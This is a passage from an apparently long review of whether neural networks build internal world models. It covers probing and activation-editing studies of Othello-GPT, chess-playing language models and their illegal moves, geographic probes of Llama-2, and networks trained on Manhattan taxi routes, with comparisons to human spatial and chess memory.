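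A short game shows why this is useful. In Li and colleagues' notation, letters label the rows from top to bottom and numbers label the columns, so A4, B4, C4 and D4 form a line down the board. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4.

| Move | Player and square | Discs captured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black C5 | D5 |
| 2 | White C4 | D4 |
| 3 | Black D3 | D4 |
| 4 | White C2 | D3 |
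| 5 | Black B4 | C4 |
| 6 | White A4 | B4, C4, D4 |

White's last move traps three black discs between A4 and the white disc on E4. Black moves next, so white discs now count as "yours", and the rule gets all three squares right.

But suppose White plays B5 on the sixth move, which captures C4, and Black replies with E3. If White now plays A4, it captures only B4, because C4 is already white, so D4 stays black. The rule still applies, since B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts D4 the wrong way. jylin04 and colleagues found that when the rule misfires like this, the network usually still reaches the right board, but in later layers, as other rules outweigh the mistake.

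The rule also works only in this part of the board. A programmer would write one instruction for capturing discs and apply it everywhere, while Othello-GPT seems to have many separate rules for particular squares. Other neurons detect a pattern of discs that makes one move legal, and the team found 610 that did this almost perfectly. Some neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which helps because some squares, such as corners, are rarely legal early in the game.

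This was an interim report, and jylin04 and colleagues could not rule out that the network also contains a compact general method. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea more systematically. It used a small decision tree, of at most four yes-or-no questions in a row about the board or the last move, to predict each neuron's activity. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth of the eight layers, such a tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activity.

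Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons that detect one pattern and measured what happened to the move it makes legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern. In positions where a different pattern made the same move legal, the figure was 0.76%. So the neurons do what their rules suggest, but the move usually kept more than 1% of its probability, and Singh and colleagues concluded that their account was missing other mechanisms. A bag of heuristics describes a large part of Othello-GPT, but probably not all of it.

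Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. An empty square is more likely to be legal as the board fills up, so a shortcut may be enough to predict legal moves. Yet editing the network's internal board late in the game still changed its predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average. The network seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

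### Whether a bag of heuristics can be a world model

One view is that calling Othello-GPT's patchwork of local rules a model of Othello overstates what the network has learned. Someone who understands the game knows a single rule for capturing discs and could apply it to a larger board or a strange position. Othello-GPT's rules just happen to agree most of the time. The network has 25 million weights and had 20 million games to learn from, yet it still makes mistakes that a program of a few dozen lines would avoid. On this view, the probes found a board because combining enough local rules nearly always gives the right board.

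On the opposite view, the heuristics explain how the network computes the board, which is a separate question from whether it has one. The rule about A4 only adjusts the network's record of three squares, and later layers use that record for every move those squares affect. This is why changing one square in the record changes the predictions it should, even on impossible boards. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) treats squares and owners as distinct concepts that combine, and finds structure in the record that a separate probe for each square would miss. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also counts Othello-GPT as having an internal model of the game.

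The second answer is better about the board, since the definition of a world model doesn't require the system to compute it elegantly. In the discussion under *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, one participant thought that such a bag might be close to the best method available to a network of this design. The first answer is right about the rules of the game, though, because nobody has found a single general rule in Othello-GPT for capturing discs. On the scale that Mitchell borrowed from Andreas, the network has a good map and keeps it up to date, but it does so with a large collection of local tricks and may fail where one is missing.

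Othello-GPT also weakens the argument Marcus made from GPT-3's mistakes. It has a representation of the board that researchers can read and edit, yet it still sometimes predicts an illegal move, so a mistake doesn't show that a world model is absent. Marcus could fairly reply that one illegal move in 10,000 is very different from GPT-3's suggestion of sawing a door in half to get a table through a doorway.

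### Retests and variations

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of synthetic games, all seven predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. But when the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was 2.8% to 5.5% for models that started from random weights, and 22% to 28% if they had learned from championship games.

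Yuan and Søgaard looked for a mapping that would line up one model's activations with another's. After this alignment, similarity scores ranged from 69% to 97%. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the original probes, but it is weaker in one important way, since the models might resemble each other because they all processed the same moves. The models in this comparison had also learned from only 20,000 games. Those trained on synthetic games still predicted illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time, so any board representation they shared can't have been very accurate. The retest does show that learning to make legal moves doesn't depend on one network design, but only the probes and edits show that a network uses a board to do it.

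In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, a move flips only the outermost two trapped discs. In another, trapped discs disappear from the board. The researchers could edit a network's internal board in one game with a probe trained on the other almost as well as with one trained on the same game, so the networks had not built a separate board for each game.

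Another variant kept the rules of Othello but scrambled the names of the squares. The probes for the two versions initially had a similarity of about 0.03. Applying a single rotation to one set at each layer raised this to 0.98, while random sets of numbers reached only 0.68 after the same treatment. (This baseline is also a reason for caution about Yuan and Søgaard's scores, although their method was different.) The network had apparently learned the same board twice under different names. It would be hard to get this result from rules about which tokens tend to follow which.

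The same early moves can be legal in both standard Othello and the two-disc variant, yet lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues traced how a network trained on both games handles this. It uses a shared representation of the board and a small additional mechanism, mostly in the fourth and fifth layers, for the squares where the boards differ. By changing the activity in those layers, they could push the network towards the legal moves of either game.

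*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traced the training signal for each square to explain why a network trained to predict the next move also learns about squares that don't affect that move. Predicting the next move provided no detectable signal for these squares. But the network can look back at its earlier activations when it predicts later moves, so training rewards it for computing information that will be useful later. It also uses the same weights at every point in the game, so a method learned for one move carries over to others. Both effects helped the network learn these squares, though it represented them less accurately than squares that mattered immediately. This fits the inductive bias results of Vafa and colleagues, in which Othello networks tended to group boards by their legal next moves.

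*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, November 2026) measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, including those that aren't its top prediction. This probability stays low for most of the game but rises to 7.1% by move 58, near the end, where Nanda and colleagues had also found the network's internal board less accurate. The researchers then fed the network illegal moves. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether a move was legal and, if not, which rule it broke. The activations also changed by an unusual amount after many illegal moves, but given one illegal and one legal move, this measure picked out the illegal one only about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cao and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the network uses any of this information to choose its moves.

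### From 60 tokens to English

Twenty million games of about 60 moves each contain some 1.2 billion moves, all legal and all made on the same kind of board. The moves in a game completely determine the state of the board. By contrast, a story in English about grape juice leaves out most of what is true of the kitchen, other texts contradict it, and some texts are false or written as jokes. Researchers studying a model trained on English also have no fixed list of squares to probe. Othello-GPT refutes the claim that next-token prediction can never produce a world model, but it can't show how often this happens in networks trained on ordinary text.

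The championship games are a little closer to ordinary text, because people chose the moves for their own reasons and many legal positions never came up. Probes recovered the board much less accurately from the Othello-GPT trained on these games, with an error of 9.4% at best. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues found that this network didn't reliably treat the same board as the same state when different moves led to it, a problem the network trained on synthetic games did not have. The championship network also produced mostly invalid games if someone replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones.

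Championship games may make a network look better than it is. The models that Yuan and Søgaard trained on all their championship games, just over 110,000, predicted illegal moves 4% to 6% of the time. The same designs trained on 200,000 random games did so 14% to 21% of the time. Good players' moves are probably easier to guess, so a network can predict legal moves by predicting what people usually play. A chatbot that answers familiar questions well could also look better than it is for this reason.

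Prior training on language helped little. In five of the seven designs that Yuan and Søgaard tested, the version already trained on text did worse on the full set of championship games than the one trained from scratch. GPT-2's error rate was 13.6% with prior training on text and 5.6% without it.

Dubois nevertheless cites Othello-GPT as the cleanest demonstration that large language models build world models in their activations. The demonstration is clean because Othello is so simple, but for the same reason the conclusion doesn't automatically apply to general language models. Matsutani and colleagues tested such models from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families on Othello and found that they did better when the prompt included worked examples. This suggests that the models can learn something useful about a game from a prompt. It doesn't show that they formed an internal representation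 of the board, because the team ran its probes and edits on a different task, the grids of unrelated words.

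## Chess: good play, illegal moves and unfamiliar positions

Critics of language models often use chess as a test because chatbots are trained on so much text about it, including the rules, strategy books and the records of millions of games. They argue that if a chatbot still can't reliably track where the pieces are, it is unlikely to have good models of less clearly defined subjects.

### The argument from illegal moves

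When Marcus asked ChatGPT in 2025 whether a queen can jump over a knight, it correctly answered no and explained why. But in a game a reader had sent him, ChatGPT tried to make that move. Marcus thinks chatbots play openings well because they can copy them. After White's first move there are only 20 possible positions, and a few of those are very common. By the middle of the game there are billions, so copying stops working and chatbots start making illegal moves. An ordinary chess program doesn't have this problem because it stores the board and updates it after every move.

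In *LLMs aren't world models* (yosefk, 2025), Yossi Kreinin, who blogs as yosefk, describes an informal experiment. A friend who is better at chess had played a new chatbot and thought it was at least as good as he was. Kreinin then played it, making weak moves that chess books rarely contain. Around move 10, the chatbot tried to move a knight that wasn't there. When he tried again in August 2025, the chatbot lost track of the board by move 9. He argues that knowing where the pieces are would help very little in predicting chess texts, so training does little to teach it.

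The missing knight is good evidence that the chatbot was wrong about the position. Other illegal moves are less clear evidence of this. In another of Marcus's examples, OpenAI's o3 tried to capture with a pawn that was shielding its king from the black queen. A player who could see the board perfectly could make the same mistake. An illegal move can come from having no record of the board, having an inaccurate one, or having an accurate one but missing a consequence of the move. Marcus blames all three kinds of error on the lack of a proper world model.

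### A small model trained on game records

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reported a world model inside a language model that plays chess. More than a year later, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had reliably found one inside a language model for any game more complicated than Othello.

Karvonen trained two small GPT-style networks on 16 million games people played on the website Lichess. The networks learned to predict the next character in each game from text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without being given any description of the board.

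The larger network, with 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It scored 64% against the leading chess engine Stockfish at its lowest level, which is rated about 1300. (Chess ratings mostly follow the Elo system, in which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%.) Karvonen checked 100 of the network's games, and by the tenth turn none of them matched any game in the training data.

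He then trained linear probes to classify each square as empty or as holding one of the six kinds of piece on either side. As in Othello, he labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours". The best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly. The figure for an untrained network was 74.7%, which is high partly because many squares are empty.

To test whether the network uses this board, Karvonen found a piece the network was about to move and deleted that piece from its activations. The edit is a subtraction, x′ = x − αp, where x is the list of activations, p is the probe's pattern for, say, "my pawn on C2", and α sets the strength of the edit. He sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions. With the edit, 92.0% of the moves were legal on a board without the piece, compared with 40.5% when he left the activations alone.

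Some of that gain is easy to get, because the unedited network usually failed by moving the deleted piece, and an edit might prevent this without changing anything else. But only 85.4% of the edited network's moves were legal on the real board, so at least 6.6% were legal only if the piece was gone, such as moving a queen onto the square where the pawn had been. These moves are harder to explain unless the network uses its record of the board to choose its moves. The edits were imperfect, since deleting one pawn also blurred the network's record of others. The result may also not hold for every chess network, because Balogh and Jelasity found no causal role for the board in most of theirs.

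Karvonen also looked for a representation of the players' skill, which the game records don't include. A probe classified White as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. He then averaged the network's activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and subtracted the weak players' average from the strong players'. The network played better when he added this difference to its activations and much worse when he subtracted it.

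| Win rate of the larger network against Stockfish's lowest level | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal starting position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Game begins with 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

After 20 random moves, the network's win rate fell by three quarters, which resembles the failure on unfamiliar positions that Marcus and yosefk describe. Adding skill recovered half of the loss, so the network could play these positions much better than it did. Karvonen suggests that it was predicting how weak players would continue, because only weak players make moves like that. The skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as played by weak players. A chatbot might play badly after strange opening moves for the same reason. This wouldn't explain why it would move a knight that isn't on the board, because weak players' recorded games also contain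 only legal moves.

Karvonen's networks show that training a model to predict chess records can lead it to track the board. A chatbot's training rewards this less, because chess is a tiny part of the text and predicting it well improves overall performance only slightly. On this explanation, a chatbot's illegal moves mainly reflect how little its training rewarded chess, not a limit of next-token prediction.

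### How leading models play now

Test results from 2025 are already a poor guide to how well chatbots play now. The Spectator called the play woeful in Kaggle's exhibition tournament for language models that August, although most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. That month, Marcus reported that GPT-5 still struggled to follow the rules. The best model in *LLM CHESS* (2025) was rated 758, about average for an online player.

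In October 2026, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimated ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on Lichess's scale for fast games, where the median grandmaster has 2730. The two tests used different scales, so subtracting one set of ratings from the other doesn't give the gain since 2025. These models play like strong amateurs, and a typical grandmaster should still score about 95% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which are probably stronger.

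Bhaskar and colleagues also connected a small language model to a neural network built for chess, which has a separate place for each of the 64 squares. They first trained the language model to answer questions about the board, including what it would look like after up to eight more moves. The combined system eventually reached a rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster. Giving the model a ready-made representation of the board is roughly what Marcus recommends, although this one is a neural network rather than a set of symbols and rules.

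The most detailed evidence on illegal moves comes from Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker's *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026). They gave models three sets of 500 positions: well-known openings, positions after ten random moves by each side, and boards with pieces scattered at random. Each prompt described the current board in full, so the models didn't need to work it out from earlier moves.

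| Share of illegal moves | Known openings | After random moves | Pieces scattered at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

(The GPT-5 figures use a different notation for the moves, so small differences between companies mean little. Claude's 72.0% includes answers that ran into a length limit, and without those it is 54.3%.)

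Because the rules are the same on every board, Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the models haven't learned a robust representation of chess. That is a reasonable reading of the first three rows. But GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made no illegal moves after random play, so an unfamiliar position alone didn't make it break the rules.

The scattered boards are also harder because the player to move is in check in 54% of them, compared with only 0.4% of the known openings. A player in check must deal with the threat to the king, which makes most moves illegal. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves on 21.9% of the scattered boards with a check and 0.9% of those without one. Most of its remaining failures therefore came from missing a check or answering it wrongly. The weaker models also did worse on scattered boards without a check, so Pleiss and colleagues' conclusion is better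 supported for them.

Showing a model the board seems to reduce illegal moves only slightly. In *ChessArena* (2025), o3 gave illegal moves in 2.1% of its answers when it played blindfold, without a description of the current board, and in 1.6% in standard play. This comparison is rough because half of its answers in standard play were in the wrong format. A list of the legal moves helped much more, cutting illegal moves from 8.7% to 0.3% for one of ByteDance's Doubao models and from 30.7% to 0.2% for a small model trained specially for chess. But a model can pick a move from a list without knowing where any piece is, so we can't infer from the improvement whether it had a good record of the board.

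Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer to imitate chess play and found that it reliably followed the rules even on boards very unlike its training data. Its strategy adapted only partly to Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and to Horde, in which one side has a large number of pawns.

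### Chess masters and random boards

People also depend on familiar positions. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces, for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a strong amateur about eight and a beginner about four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, all three placed only a few correctly, and the master did no better than the others. They concluded that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and don't have unusually good memories in general.

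This experiment had only three participants, and later work corrected the most famous part of the result. Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed later experiments in *Recall of Rapidly Presented Random Chess Positions Is a Function of Skill* (1996) and found that strong players usually remember random positions somewhat better than weak ones, though the gap is much smaller than for real positions. Small familiar groups of pieces occur by chance even on a random board, and someone who knows more groups will recognize more of them. In 2017, Giovanni Sala and Gobet combined studies from several fields and found a correlation of 0.41 between expertise and memory for random material.

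Doing worse on unfamiliar positions does not show that a system lacks a world model. Chess masters have a model of the board, yet they lose most of their advantage in memory when the position makes no sense. Even a chess engine that stores the board explicitly plays worse on some kinds of position. Pleiss and colleagues measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. For Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine, the average was about 4 on its best category of positions and 54 on its worst. For GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, counting only legal moves, it was 9 on known openings and 186 on boards with scattered pieces. GPT-5 played much worse than the engine, but both became much less accurate on their worst positions.

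Finding the best move in an odd position is hard for good players too. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses positions from games that began with six random moves by each side. Five experienced players each tried about 20 of them. The two best got 75% right, and a player rated 2265 got 50%. In December 2025, no leading model reached 40% on the full set, which was slightly easier for the models than the puzzles given to the players.

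Masters and language models are less alike in how they handle the rules. Chase and Simon tested memory after a five-second look, but a master who can't remember a random board can still play legal moves while looking at it. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan in which experts and novices looked for checks on boards that showed the pieces as either the usual symbols or letters. The letters slowed both groups down, but both made errors less than 1% of the time with either kind of board.

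GPT-5 was also slower, in a sense, on unfamiliar boards. With moderate reasoning, it used about 3,400 tokens per known opening and 17,000 per scattered board. Kreinin thinks people differ from chatbots because a person who gives a careless answer would get it right if the stakes were high enough. The nearest equivalent for a model is longer reasoning, which removed most but not all of GPT-5's illegal moves. A human player with unlimited time would presumably make illegal moves less than 12% of the time.

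The comparison is less clear for games like Kreinin's, where the chatbot had only the list of moves. A person in that situation is playing blindfold, and many casual players would also lose track of a knight by move 10. Unlike them, though, the chatbot can look back at every move, and a casual player with a written list could work out the position with a pencil. Nobody has given people the scattered boards that Pleiss and colleagues used, so there is still no direct comparison. Beginners would be the most interesting group to test, because more than half of those boards require a player to notice a check.

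## Maps: cities inside Llama-2 and a model trained on New York taxi routes

Chess is a tiny part of a language model's training text, but almost every kind of writing mentions places, and anyone can check where a city is. Two studies of maps seem to support opposite conclusions. In one, researchers drew a recognizable map of the world from the activations of Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. In the other, networks that gave nearly perfect directions in Manhattan behaved as if the city had streets that don't exist.

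### Reading locations from names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, with their latitudes and longitudes. They made similar lists for the United States and New York City, and three lists with dates: when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when the New York Times published headlines. They ran each name or headline through Llama-2 and recorded the activations at its last token.

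A linear probe then estimated latitude and longitude as two weighted sums of those activations. Gurnee and Tegmark trained it on some of the names, tested it on the rest and measured the fit by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that only matches guessing the average scores 0.

| R² on new names | 7 billion weights | 13 billion | 70 billion |
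|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The fit improved with model size on every list. It was worst for New York City, where many of the places are obscure schools, bridges and housing projects. Asking for the location in the prompt made almost no difference, so the information seems to be available whenever the name appears. But putting ten random tokens before the name made the fit noticeably worse.

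A good fit doesn't prove that the model has a map. If Llama-2 recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could still learn from its own training data where France is and put every French town in the middle of it. The map would then be in the probe rather than in Llama-2.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to the place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guesses would score 0.5. For the largest model, the error averaged 0.07 with no country left out and 0.16 when the place's country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They called this weak evidence that the model represents position itself. When they left out a borough of New York, the error was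 0.43, not much better than chance.

They also found "space neurons", single neurons whose activity tracks the location of both cities and natural landmarks. When they fixed one at zero in the smallest model, the model became much worse at predicting the word "Europe" in a sentence about Mount Etna being one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes. Fixing a similar "time neuron" at different values changed the decade that the model gave for a song, a film and a book. So the neurons affect predictions about places and dates. Edits to Othello-GPT's board changed that model's answers to match, but these experiments don't show that moving a city on the internal map would do the same.

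### Whether a correlation can be a map

In *muddles about models*, Marcus accepted Gurnee and Tegmark's results but rejected their conclusion, which the version he answered stated as a claim that language models learn "literal world models". He argued that a correlation between a city's location and what people write about it is not a map. Texts about Texas mention both Dallas and Austin, and researchers had recovered rough geography from such patterns in 2009 and 2017 with much simpler methods. The paper's current abstract claims only "basic ingredients of a world model", and Gurnee and Tegmark say their map is not a dynamic, causal model.

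Marcus also quoted Ernest Davis, who noticed that the published map puts a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic. Davis was willing to bet that Llama-2 would not use those positions if asked for the distance between two of these cities. He added that the map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees, although the two ends should meet.

The cities placed in the Atlantic are only weak evidence that Llama-2 lacks an accurate map, because the probe may have caused the error. A probe trained to minimize squared error pulls uncertain predictions towards the average location. Only about 30% of the places are in the Americas, so the average is far to the east, and an American town that the probe can't locate well is likely to be placed in the ocean.

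Davis's point about longitude also applies to the probe, which Gurnee and Tegmark trained to output longitude as a single number. It couldn't have returned a loop whatever Llama-2 contains, much as labelling the pieces black and white obscured the board in Othello-GPT. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained probes on two smaller models and measured errors as distances over the Earth's surface. For GPT-Neo, one of the two, this separated the countries more clearly than squared errors in degrees did.

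Davis's question about use is harder to answer. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-Neo a city's name followed by "is located in the country of" and edited its activations so that the probe's estimate of the city's location moved closer to the truth or farther from it. Moving the estimate closer raised the share of correct answers by only about 0.2 percentage points. Moving it away lowered the share by about 50 points, to nearly zero, but an edit that large may simply have damaged the network.

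In another test, they moved Tokyo to the position of Buenos Aires. A separate classifier, trained to read the country from the model's last layer, then scored Argentina higher and Japan lower, but not by enough to change its answer. The evidence that the model uses these positions is therefore much weaker than in Othello, where edits produced almost exactly the right moves.

Marcus's point about simpler methods has become stronger since 2023. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the world test with static word vectors, fixed lists of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near each word. Averaging the vectors for the words in a place's name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with about 0.87 for the smallest Llama-2. Part of the gap came from ambiguous names. Vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which separate London in Ontario from London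 in England, reached 0.79. The article vectors still had a typical error of 2,450 kilometres, compared with 760 for Llama-2.

Barenholtz also found that R² is a poor test of a map. Someone who knew only each place's country, and always guessed that country's average location, would score about 0.96, more than Llama-2. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, every method did worse than a constant guess.

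Still, Llama-2's activations encode more about a place's location than its country. After Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that the country could predict, a new probe ordered places within countries with a correlation of about 0.55. Gurnee and Tegmark's R² of 0.80 inside the United States, which Barenholtz didn't retest, also suggests this, although knowing the state would explain some of it.

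Researchers can also find geographic structure without training a probe on thousands of coordinates. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used embeddings, the lists of numbers that some commercial models return for a text. They subtracted the embeddings of a few examples at one end of a scale from those at the other end, ranked other texts along the resulting line, and recovered meaningful geographic order. Word associations could also produce that order, so this result doesn't answer Barenholtz.

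*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that certain regularities in how often words appear together give word vectors an orderly shape. For example, how often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The paper argues that the same kind of regularity explains why a linear probe can read latitude and longitude.

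Marcus could take this as confirmation that there is only correlation here, but a good map drawn from a table of distances between cities is still a map. Everything Llama-2 has about geography must come from patterns in text, so the source of the information can't decide the question. Whether the system can use the information for something new matters more.

### Directions in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested this kind of use in a 2024 study. Records of Manhattan taxi rides give only the pick-up and drop-off points, so they generated routes between those points on a map with 4,580 junctions. Each training sequence gave the start and the destination, then the compass direction of each step. They trained one network on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after street lengths were altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

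All three did very well on the usual tests. Their top prediction was a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and a probe could read the current junction from their activations in 91% to 99% of cases. On new trips, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid. The first network found the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

The state is the current junction and the destination. The team's first new test, compression, takes two different sequences that lead to the same state, so the same continuations should be possible after both. The researchers drew 30 continuations in which the network gave every turn a probability above 1% after the first sequence, then checked whether every turn also had a probability above 1% after the second. The pair failed if any continuation fell short.

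The second test, distinction, uses pairs of sequences that lead to different states. The researchers listed the shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not the second, and measured what share of these the network allowed after the first sequence and rejected after the second. A perfect map would score 1 on both tests.

They also forced detours by giving each turn a small chance of being replaced with another legal one.

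| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of a detour per turn | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, with imitated traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa said that accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67% when 1% of the streets were closed. In the published experiment, the 1% is the chance of a forced turn at each step, and no street stays closed. The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 tokens, so roughly a third of trips should include at least one forced turn. About the same share failed, which suggests that the first network rarely recovered from even one detour.

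The low distinction scores are harder to interpret. A network trained on shortest routes can be expected to give a legal turn away from the destination a probability below 1%, because none of its training routes would include that turn. Its score therefore partly reflects what it learned about the routes, and it may represent the streets more accurately than the score suggests. The detours are a fairer test, since the network only has to reach the destination from wherever it is.

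Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the map that each network's routes implied. They kept the real junctions and followed the routes, and when a network took a street that doesn't exist, they added one, chosen to make as many of the next turns as possible valid. The maps had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and flyovers crossing other streets. When they instead added random mistakes to perfect routes, at the same rate as the network's errors, the map was much closer to Manhattan, so the network's mistakes were not just occasional slips in otherwise correct routes.

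The main illustration of impossible streets comes from the random-walk network. In the detour test, 97% of this network's routes were still valid when half of its turns were subject to replacement, although MIT reported that detours made all the navigation models fail. So a network can find its way even if the map reconstructed from its routes looks strange. A network could also produce an impossible turn because it has the wrong position on a correct street map, and the reconstruction would record that error as a false street.

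Random walks probably gave the best results because they include turns that a sensible driver wouldn't make. The random-walk network was also trained on far more data, about 4.7 billion tokens compared with 120 million for the shortest routes. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because the network trained on imitated traffic had 1.7 billion tokens and did no better than the one trained on shortest routes. Similarly, Othello networks trained on random games produced a more consistent board than those trained on championship games.

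### Why both results can be true

The taxi networks show within a single system how the two studies fit together. A probe could read the current junction from the first network 91% of the time, yet the network passed the compression test only 10% of the time. If researchers had stopped at the probe, they would have announced a map of Manhattan. If they had run only the new tests, they might have concluded that the network had no record of its position. (Vafa and a partly different team later found a similar gap between prediction and understanding in networks trained on planetary orbits.)

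Coordinates are also the wrong kind of information for some tasks. A driver can work out how far apart two junctions are from their latitudes and longitudes, but not whether a street connects them or which way the traffic runs. A subway map shows which stations are connected but distorts the distances between them. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for coordinates, while Vafa and colleagues tested for connections.

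A model may not use coordinates even when they would be enough to answer a question. Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-weight Llama-2 for the compass direction from one city to another. The models could recall accurate coordinates when asked, but didn't seem to use them to find the direction. For Portland, Oregon, and Toronto, GPT-4 printed the correct coordinates and still got the direction wrong. This is close to what Davis predicted, although the models are now old, and in the main questions they were asked for only the direction, with no room to work it out first.

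*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found a similar weakness in other spatial tasks. A probe could recover some spatial information from the models, with an R² of up to about 0.40, and altering the activations changed the models' answers. But the information was fragmented, depended on how the task was worded, and was only weakly connected to the models' decisions.

### Distorted maps in people's heads

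Fulman and colleagues took several of their questions from experiments on people. In 1978, the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe asked people in San Diego to draw a line showing the direction of Reno, Nevada. Most drew it pointing northeast, but Reno is northwest of San Diego. Stevens and Coupe concluded that people remember the relative positions of states and use them to work out where cities are. Nevada is mostly east of California, so people put Reno east of San Diego.

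People make similar mistakes with continents. Many think of Europe as directly across from the United States and don't realize that Monaco is farther north than Chicago. The San Francisco Bay Area runs diagonally, but people tend to straighten the coast in their minds and put Berkeley northeast of Stanford, when it is northwest.

Fulman and colleagues asked each model the San Diego question ten times. GPT-3.5 was right eight times, GPT-4 twice and Llama-2 never. On the seven questions where the larger region suggests the wrong direction, GPT-4 got about 33% right and Llama-2 about 7%, but all three models got at least 85% right on the other seven. These results are good support for one part of the argument from human error. The people in San Diego put Reno in the wrong direction even though they clearly knew a lot about where places are, so making that mistake doesn't show that a person or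 model has no map.

In Barenholtz's result, Llama-2 gets a city's country right but its position within the country somewhat wrong. This isn't evidence that the model lacks anything like a human map, since people also seem to store places by region. But Llama-2 may have picked up the error from texts by people who had made it, rather than from storing places by region itself, and a small set of city pairs can't rule that out.

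People's knowledge of routes isn't geometrically consistent either. In 1983, Ian Moar and Gordon Bower reported that people remember street corners as closer to right angles than they are. When people estimated the angles between three streets that form a triangle, their estimates added up to more than 180 degrees, which is impossible on a flat map.

*Wormholes in virtual space* (2017), by William Warren and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people walked through a virtual maze with two hidden "wormholes" that moved them to another place and turned them around. No flat map could represent this maze, yet the participants learned it and reported noticing nothing odd. When they had to take a shortcut to a target, the wormholes shifted their direction by about 40 degrees. Warren and colleagues concluded that people store something like a network of places and paths, with rough distances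 and angles attached.

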